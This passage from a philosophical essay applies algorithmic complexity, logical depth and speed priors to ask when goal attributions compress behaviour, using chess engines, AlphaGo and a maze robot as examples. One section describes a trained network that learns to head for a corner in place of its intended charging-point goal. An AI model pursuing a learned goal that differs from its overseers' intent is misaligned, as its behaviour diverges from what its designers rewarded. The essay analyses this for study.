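However, a perfect planner doesn't predict all of this network's moves. Ruoss and colleagues found that the network approximates Stockfish very well but not perfectly, solving 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the engine that scored its training moves. Specifying the network's mistakes and its choices between equally good moves would take extra bits. The weights predict every move, but they save at most 4.9 bits per move over treating all 30 legal moves as equally likely. At that rate, they save more than their own length only after about 55 million moves, or 1.4 million games.

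### Behaviour that takes a long time to compute

The physicist Charles Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, wanted to measure how much computation an object's history plausibly involved. Let P(x) be the probability that a random program prints x and halts, and let P_t(x) be the probability that it does so within t steps. In Bennett's definition, x is t deep with b bits of confidence if

P_t(x) / P(x) < 2^(−b)

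A string x with high *logical depth* gets nearly all its probability from slow programs. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) uses a closely related definition, in which depth is the shortest running time among programs that output x and can be compressed by at most b bits.

Random strings are shallow, because a fast program can contain the string and print it. A long run of zeros is shallow too, because a short loop produces it quickly. Bennett's candidate for a deep string is the second million digits of π. A short program can compute them, but it has to work through the first million, and nobody knows a much faster short program.

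Optimal behaviour can be deep for a similar reason. The goal of winning at chess only determines how to score a finished game, and working out which moves lead to a win can take far more computing. Suppose a perfect player with a fixed rule for ties plays 100 games, and the observer already has the opponents' moves. A fast program that lists the player's 4,000 moves needs 19,600 bits plus the rules, while the exhaustive planner needs about 6,200 bits in all. Unless some fast program of intermediate length exists, the record is deep with more than 13,000 bits of confidence. Nobody has ruled out such a program, just as nobody has proved that the digits of π are deep. A short goal doesn't guarantee deep behaviour, because in Nim the rule about counting ones in each column gives perfect play almost instantly.

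Depth isn't evidence of a goal either. If a robot's moves spelled out the second million digits of π, its behaviour would be as deep as those digits.

A player can also reply quickly and still be deep if the long computation happened earlier. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, without using any human games. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that the games' rules and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, although the resulting network is large. Ruoss and colleagues report that its chess network has 27.6 million parameters and was trained on 44 million games. If it evaluated 400 positions for each move, training took roughly 10^22 operations, which add 73 bits to the Levin cost of a program that repeats the training. Such a program, started from the same random seed, therefore has a far lower Levin cost than the list of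 weights, even if it must reproduce the network's exact moves.

### When goals get their planning for free

Orseau and colleagues remark that a speed prior over devices greatly weakens the translation from goals to devices. The size of the effect depends on the version of the prior. Suppose that a goal of ℓ(u) bits still has weight 2^(−ℓ(u)), regardless of its planner's length or running time, while devices have the weights that Filan and colleagues propose. The device that copies the goal is c + ℓ(u) bits long and takes t steps to produce the record, so its weight is 2^(−c−ℓ(u))/t. The limit on the goal's lead therefore rises from c to c + log₂ t bits.

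For chess, the increase is about 400 bits. The limit then rises slowly as the record gets longer, because a million moves take a million times as long to compute as one, and that adds only 20 bits. "Greatly" seems too strong a word for this change. The change is much larger if each move takes longer to compute than the last. If the planner's work doubles with every move, the limit rises by one bit per move and the lead may grow forever.

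Schmidhuber's original version has a bigger effect, because it makes the copy's weight about 2^(−2c−2ℓ(u))/t. The limit becomes 2c + ℓ(u) + log₂ t, so longer goals can have larger leads. For example, a device of 10,000 bits that runs for a million steps has a weight of 2^(−20,020). The trivial reward for the same behaviour might take 10,020 bits, for a weight of 2^(−10,020). The goal class then leads by 10,000 bits, even though the only goal is to do what the device does.

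Orseau and colleagues double the length penalty on goals to stop everything from looking like an agent in this way. The doubling matches the double counting in Schmidhuber's prior. It lowers the trivial reward's weight to 2^(−20,040), which puts the device 20 bits ahead.

The correction doesn't penalize the goal for running time, though. If the device took 10^120 steps instead of a million, the trivial reward would still lead by about 360 bits. Doubling the penalty on goals also suits only Schmidhuber's version. In the variant by Filan and colleagues, each bit of a device counts once, so doubling puts a 10,000-bit goal at a 10,000-bit disadvantage. A more direct correction would divide the goal's weight by the time its planner takes. Both classes would then have the same time penalty, and the lead would again be limited to c when each bit of program counts once.

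Penalising running time otherwise does little to exclude trivial rewards. A greedy planner has to run the copied policy once for each action it considers. With four actions, this makes it four times slower, which adds 2 bits to the penalty. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that the planner can avoid even this slowdown by checking whether the reward's code has the form of a wrapper around a policy and, if so, taking out the policy and running it once.

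### Kosoy's five prices

Kosoy's version of goal-directed intelligence for limited computing power distinguishes between preparing a policy and using it. A program first writes out a circuit. The circuit then reads the inputs one at a time, produces outputs and updates a finite memory. Writing the circuit is like training a system, and running it is like using the trained system. Kosoy puts a price on five resources:

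- the length of the program;
- the time the program takes to write the circuit;
- the memory the program needs to write it;
- the size of the circuit, which stands for the computing time per step;
- the space the circuit uses, which is its depth or the number of bits it remembers between steps, whichever is larger.

She takes logarithms of the two times, multiplies each quantity by its weight and adds the results. Length has a weight of 1, and any of the other weights may be zero. Because of the logarithms, a brute-force search over n bits adds about as much to the total as writing those n bits into the program. For example, a program can find a 20-bit password by trying about a million candidates, or it can contain the password. If time has a weight of 1, either method adds about 20 bits to the total.

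Kosoy then uses this total in place of Kolmogorov complexity. A policy can now get a high score even when a short planner exists, because solving a planning problem may take far more computing than checking how well an outcome serves the goal. In chess, a weight of 1 on time lets the search add up to about 400 bits to the score. A weight of 10 raises that to 4,000 bits, unless some program with a lower total plays equally well.

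### A hard limit on time

Finzi and colleagues limit running time instead of penalising it. They consider only programs that finish within a time T, and choose the one that gives the shortest expected code length. If T is 10^15 steps per move, this limit excludes every exhaustive chess planner in the table, however short its program is. It also excludes Shannon's dictionary, because a program of more than 10^42 bits takes too long to read.

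Goal explanations can survive a limit on running time in a weaker form. Shannon suggested that a chess program search a few moves ahead and use a formula to score positions where the game isn't over. His example counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. A formula like this adds little to the program's length, but the program now pursues a high score as a substitute for winning and will sometimes make mistakes.

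If the time limit applies only to devices, only the goal class can use the exhaustive planner. The goal class's lead can grow with every game, provided that no fast device plays perfectly. But the trivial reward for any slow computation gets the same advantage, as it did when the devices were finite automata. If the limit applies to both classes, a device can again copy any goal hypothesis that meets the limit, as long as there is enough time left for the copying.

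### Saving computation and saving description

Dennett valued goals partly for the computation they save, but this saving can reduce the Levin cost very little. In his example of a chess player in the Game of Life, updating 10^13 cells through 100,000 ticks takes about 10^18 steps. Avoiding this work lowers the Levin cost by only 60 bits, so a description in terms of chess has the lower Levin cost only if it adds fewer than 60 bits of program and residual.

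With a hard limit below 10^18 steps, nobody can run the full simulation, so the comparison changes. Finzi and colleagues describe the same contrast for simpler patterns in the Game of Life. An observer with unlimited computing power can simulate every cell, while a limited one has to learn which kinds of moving object appear and how they behave. The limited observer may therefore need a longer program than the rules that produced the data.

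The same conflict arises in chess, where the search has the shorter description but the network is the better choice for someone who needs a prediction within a minute. A thermostat presents no such conflict, because the rule about starting the heating is both shorter and quicker than planning.

In a footnote to *Real Patterns*, Dennett says that the intentional stance can usually rule out only 90% of the legal moves in chess. That leaves three moves out of 30 and saves about 3.3 of the 4.9 bits needed to specify each move. A skilled opponent can make this prediction in seconds, without anything like an exhaustive search, because they have learned from years of play which moves are promising. To them, the goal seems to be both a short description and a quick way to predict moves, because they don't have to write that experience down. A program that contained this experience would probably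 be more like the network than like Shannon's search. A beginner who knows only the rules and the goal has the short description, but can't work out the best move from it before the game ends.

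## What if the mechanism is known, or its physics or origin gives a shorter account?

An observer who sees only a chess program's moves has to guess what produces them, but someone with a copy of the program can run it on the same position to see its reply. Even an observer who has no copy may not need a stated goal or a table of responses to account for the moves. A separate program could simulate the laws of nature and specify the system's location, or it could repeat the training or evolution that produced the system.

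### When the observer has the program

The *conditional complexity* K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives y as an extra input. If a deterministic system runs the program m, then

K(outputs | m, inputs) ≤ r

where r is the length of the instruction "run m on the inputs", perhaps 20 bits. This limit doesn't depend on how long the record is or how complicated m is. If the system tosses coins, m gives the right odds, and no other hypothesis can do better on average.

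A copy of m also lowers the goal's maximum lead. The device mixture now includes "run m" with a weight of 2^(−20), and that device predicts every output, so D never falls below 2^(−20). G can't exceed 1, so the lead can't exceed 20 bits, even if the planner's 2,000 bits don't count. If those bits don't count, the robot's 13-bit goal could still be 7 bits shorter than the instruction to run m, but learning the planner's error rate removes that advantage within about 130 moves.

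The scientist with the blob would be in the same position if she knew how it worked. McGregor and Chrisley imagine a rule that gives the blob's position each second from its position one second earlier and the ball's release. Applying the rule three times gives the blob's exact position at 3 seconds. Interpolating from the usual end state gives only the correct half of the floor, and perhaps not even that for the first few seconds. McGregor and Chrisley regard both methods as equally scientific because each uses different knowledge. But an observer with the rule and unlimited computing power can also work out the end state, so interpolation adds nothing.

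### Does agency vanish?

The formula of Orseau and colleagues implies that an observer who receives m should soon stop favouring the goal class. The Martian argument suggests that a system has goals only for observers who need to attribute goals to it to predict it. If so, no system is an agent to an observer who has its program.

This view is consistent, but it oddly implies that if the robot's manufacturer published the code, the robot would stop being an agent for everyone who downloaded it, although nothing about the robot had changed. The alternative is to treat agency as a pattern in m, which is there whether or not anyone has a copy of m. Publishing the code changes how many bits an observer needs to predict the robot, but it doesn't change K(m).

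To find the pattern, we could ask whether m compresses to a goal and a planner. The text of the program is the wrong thing to compress, however. Suppose the robot has a million bits of software, most of it for running the motors and the display. Let g be the planner together with the goal. An identity that Finzi and colleagues list, the symmetry of information, says that up to small terms

K(m) + K(g | m) = K(g) + K(m | g)

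Knowing g can therefore shorten the shortest description of m by at most K(g), which is 2,013 bits for the robot and may be a tiny fraction of the software. It is better to compress the policy that m computes, because g accounts for all of it if the observer has the map.

Suppose an engineer changes part of m to give the robot a new destination, and the observer wants the shortest program for the new behaviour given the old m. If m contains a search routine, the observer has to specify where m stores the destination (20 bits in a million-bit program), the new cell (13 bits) and how to make the edit (say 20 bits), which takes 53 bits in all. If m is a table with the same behaviour, the new destination changes entries all over the maze, so it is shorter to ignore the table and write out a planner with the new cell, which takes 2,013 bits. The difference of nearly 2,000 bits is the interpreter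 constant again, which the observer saves when m already contains a planner.

The simple rule for the empty grid would pass this test too. Replacing the map is a better test, because a program that plans will find its way through the new maze with no other changes, whereas the rule "go across, then up or down" has no map to replace.

Goals can become useful for prediction again if someone changes m without telling the observer. Suppose the old software looked only ten moves ahead, and the engineer installs a routine that searches all the way to the goal. The old m now mispredicts some moves. The hypothesis "m without the ten-move limit", which is both an edit of a known mechanism and a goal hypothesis, soon saves more bits than it adds.

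An observer who knows a system's mechanism does not need its goal to predict its behaviour, as long as the mechanism stays the same. The goal may still be part of the mechanism, and it matters again when the mechanism changes.

### Running the laws of nature

An observer who doesn't have the robot's software may still know some physics. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that a theory of the whole universe predicts nothing until it also specifies where the observer is. His extreme example is the string formed by writing 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary, one after another. A very short program prints this string, which contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe. But specifying where that record begins takes as many bits as the record itself.

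Hutter therefore adds the lengths of two programs. One generates the universe, and the other finds the observer in it and extracts what the observer sees. If the second program extracts a robot's moves instead, the same method can describe the robot without either program having to mention a goal.

Hutter roughly estimates that a program for the standard model of particle physics with gravity would take 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits. He conjectures that the shortest version might be only a tenth as long. Specifying a location takes far fewer bits. Hutter allows 75 bits to pick out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 for the Earth among the planets and 33 for one person among 7 billion.

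We can also give the robot's address without using stars or planets. The observable universe has a volume of about 3.6 × 10^80 cubic metres and is about 4.4 × 10^17 seconds old. Picking out one cubic metre takes 268 bits and one second takes 59, so the address is about 330 bits long. The program must then follow the robot as it moves and translate arrangements of particles into "left" or "right". If that takes another 1,000 bits, and if the laws are deterministic, the whole description takes between about 17,000 and 161,000 bits.

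The goal hypothesis takes only 2,013 bits when the observer has the map, so physics is a poor way to describe this robot alone. But an observer who already uses the laws of nature to predict everything else has to add only the 1,330 bits for the address and the translation, which is less than the goal and planner take.

Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, gives a reason to expect an unlimited observer to have such laws. He starts from an observer's data, without assuming an external world, and lets the Solomonoff prior determine the chances of what comes next. He proves that these chances converge to those of a given computable law μ with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)), which favours simple laws. His later essay, *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), presents the apparent external world as a prediction of this approach.

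Müller also argues, without a full proof, that laws plus a location are the wrong account of a system whose own state is much simpler than the laws and location. The robot is such a system if the observer doesn't already have the laws, but a person probably isn't. Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, puts the memory capacity of a human brain at a petabyte (8 × 10^15 bits) or more. An invented brain state with human characteristics might take about that many bits to describe. Leuenberger argues that the brain state of someone who really lived takes far fewer, because a program can run the laws of physics and extract it. His conclusion depends heavily on the assumption, made for simplicity, that physics is deterministic.

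### The cost of chance events

When the laws give only probabilities, Hutter adds a third term to the description:

length of the laws + length of the locating program + |log₂ P(observations)|

Quantum theory is usually understood as truly random, and Hutter says this adds "huge additive constants" to otherwise elegant theories. Müller gives the example of a physicist who measures a particle's spin alternately in two perpendicular directions. Each result is equivalent to a fair coin toss. The law takes a few lines to state, but a record of a billion measurements takes about a billion bits.

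A description of the robot needs bits only for the chance events that affect it, because the probability of its moves is a sum over all the histories that lead to them. But the chosen cubic metre contains this robot only if a planet formed there, life developed on it, and somebody built the machine and brought it to that spot. For an observer who already has the laws, the goal hypothesis is about 680 bits longer than the address and translation. If the robot's existence depended on just 700 events with even odds, physics would lose this advantage. Nobody knows the real number, but it is hard to believe it is that small.

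The program can't avoid this added length by searching for the robot. Müller shows why by supposing a universe large enough to contain 10^90 Boltzmann brains, which are copies of an observer's brain that form by chance. A short program can scan the universe for records of observers, but it is extremely unlikely to output one particular record. A program that looks for that record has to contain it. In the same way, a search for "the machine that makes these moves" has to include the moves. A search for "a machine that heads for the charging point" would be shorter, but it would include the goal, and probably a planner to recognise which moves serve it.

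An observer who has recorded the Earth's history for other reasons has already described most of the relevant chance events, so finding one more robot could take very few extra bits.

Physicists and computer scientists disagree about whether chance really adds length to a physical account. Hutter cites Schmidhuber's view that quantum events only look random and come from a short program. Chance would then add only the length of that program, as it does for a robot's pseudo-random errors. Hutter has himself argued that belief in true randomness may be unscientific, but nobody has found a short program that produces quantum events.

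The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics doesn't make the description of this robot much shorter. It says that every possible outcome happens, each in its own branch of the universe. Müller discusses an argument by the physicist Max Tegmark that the universe as a whole has a very short description, because a program needs only the laws, a simple starting state and the time that has passed. But the observations within a typical branch are still complex. To describe this robot, a program has to pick out a branch in which somebody built it, and that takes about as many bits as listing the chance events.

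For a simple system, physics with a location is therefore the shorter account only if the observer already has the laws and most of the history, or if very little happens by true chance. It is more likely to be shorter than the full mechanism of a brain, where it may replace a petabyte of detail. The program doesn't state the goal in either case, but it simulates a robot with a destination in its memory. A short addition to the program could read that destination out, so the observer could derive the goal from the physics without assuming it.

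### AlphaGo's policy network

Orseau and colleagues used AlphaGo's policy network as their example of a system with a long mechanical description and a short goal. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) puts the number of weights at about 4.6 million, which take 147 million bits at 32 bits each. The weights only look arbitrary, though, because a training procedure produced them. For any procedure f and starting material x,

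K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a small constant. Here f is the training code, and x is the training data together with the random seed.

The saving depends on how the network learned. AlphaGo's developers first trained it on 160,000 human games of about 200 moves each. Naming one of the 361 points on the board takes 8.5 bits, so listing all 32 million moves takes 272 million bits, nearly twice as many as listing the weights does.

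Finzi and colleagues describe a better method, *prequential coding*. The partly trained network predicts the next move, the code records only the bits needed to correct the prediction, and the network then trains on that move. Anyone decoding the file repeats these steps and ends up with both the games and the weights. If the corrections averaged 3 bits per move, the total would be 96 million bits, about a third less than the list of weights. So Orseau and colleagues are right that this network's mechanical description is long, unless the observer already has the games.

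The developers then improved the network by having it play against earlier versions of itself. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), this took one day and 10,000 batches of 128 games. A program that has the first network can regenerate all 1.28 million games from the code and a seed. The improved network might therefore add only 100,000 bits to the description, even if every weight changed. AlphaZero used no human games, so its whole description could be about 100,000 bits.

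This works only if the program can repeat the training exactly. *Learning to Play* reports that the first stage of AlphaGo's training took 340 million steps. If small timing differences between processors affected the result, the program would have to record them, and even one bit per step would take more than twice as many bits as listing the weights. The observer could ignore the timing and train a similar network, but every move on which the two networks differed would add residual bits.

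The goal still gives the shorter account of a few games. Suppose it takes 5,000 bits to describe the goal of winning, the rules of Go and an exhaustive planner, plus 5 bits for each of the network's moves because the network doesn't play perfectly. A list of weights that predicts every move is shorter than this account only after about 29 million moves. For a network like AlphaZero, a training program of 100,000 bits is shorter after about 19,000 moves, or 190 games. The advantage that Orseau and colleagues describe can therefore disappear about 1,500 times sooner when the observer describes the training instead of the weights.

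### Does the network pursue its training objective?

A training program usually states an objective, but this may not be the goal that the network appears to have. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) explains that the first stage of training AlphaGo's policy network maximised the probability of the move that a human had played. The resulting network predicted 57% of human moves correctly in positions it hadn't trained on. Training rewarded winning only in the second stage.

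The second network beat the first in 80% of their games. Without searching ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program, while an earlier network trained only on human moves won 11%. "It wants to win at Go" therefore describes the second network better than the first. Yet AlphaGo used the first network to choose which moves its search should consider. *Learning to Play* reports that the developers suggested the first network worked better in the search because it offered a wider range of good moves.

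Even when the objective is to win, the training program doesn't show that the network pursues that objective. Suppose an engineer trains a network to steer the maze robot and rewards it for reaching the charging point, which is always in the top right corner. The network may learn to go to the charging point or to that corner. Both habits earn the same reward during training, so we can't tell from the objective which one the network learned.

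Suppose the network has learned to go to the corner, and the engineer moves the charging point. A goal hypothesis that uses the training objective makes wrong predictions. The training program still predicts every move, because it reproduces the weights, which the objective only partly shaped, and then runs the network. A goal hypothesis with the corner as its destination also predicts the moves, and it is much shorter than the training program if a planner chooses the same routes as the network.

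The training program contains an objective, which may or may not be the network's goal. The program gives a shorter account of the behaviour than the goal hypothesis does when the network has many quirks that a goal doesn't predict and the record is long enough to offset the length of the training code and data. The objective is still useful evidence because it suggests which goals to test first, ideally in situations that didn't come up in training.

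### Evolution as a short description

Evolution could provide a similar account of animals, but a program that simulates it doesn't have to state an objective. It only has to simulate organisms that vary, inherit their parents' traits and reproduce at different rates. Biologists may summarise the result as selection favouring more descendants, but this is often a poor guess at what an animal pursues. For example, an animal that likes sweet things will eat an artificial sweetener with no food value. We could predict this by assuming that it seeks sweet food, but not by assuming that it seeks as many descendants as possible.

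Evolution also has no known random seed, so a program that simulates it has to specify the mutations and accidents that mattered, just as the physics program does. The genome is a partial record of them. A human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits at 2 bits each, which is less than a millionth of Leuenberger's petabyte. To get from the genome to an adult's behaviour, a program would also need the laws of development, the person's experiences and any chance events in the growth of the brain. The experiences add no bits if the observer already has them as inputs.

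This could make the genome a much shorter starting point than a full description of the brain, but it is still very long compared with a goal and a planner. Suppose a program based on the genome predicted someone's behaviour well enough to save one bit per second over a goal hypothesis. Over 80 years it would save about 2.5 billion bits, less than half the length of the genome, so the goal would still give the shorter account of a single life. But people's genomes are nearly identical, so an observer of many people would need to describe the shared part only once. At the same rate, the bits saved would exceed the length of the genome after about three lifetimes.
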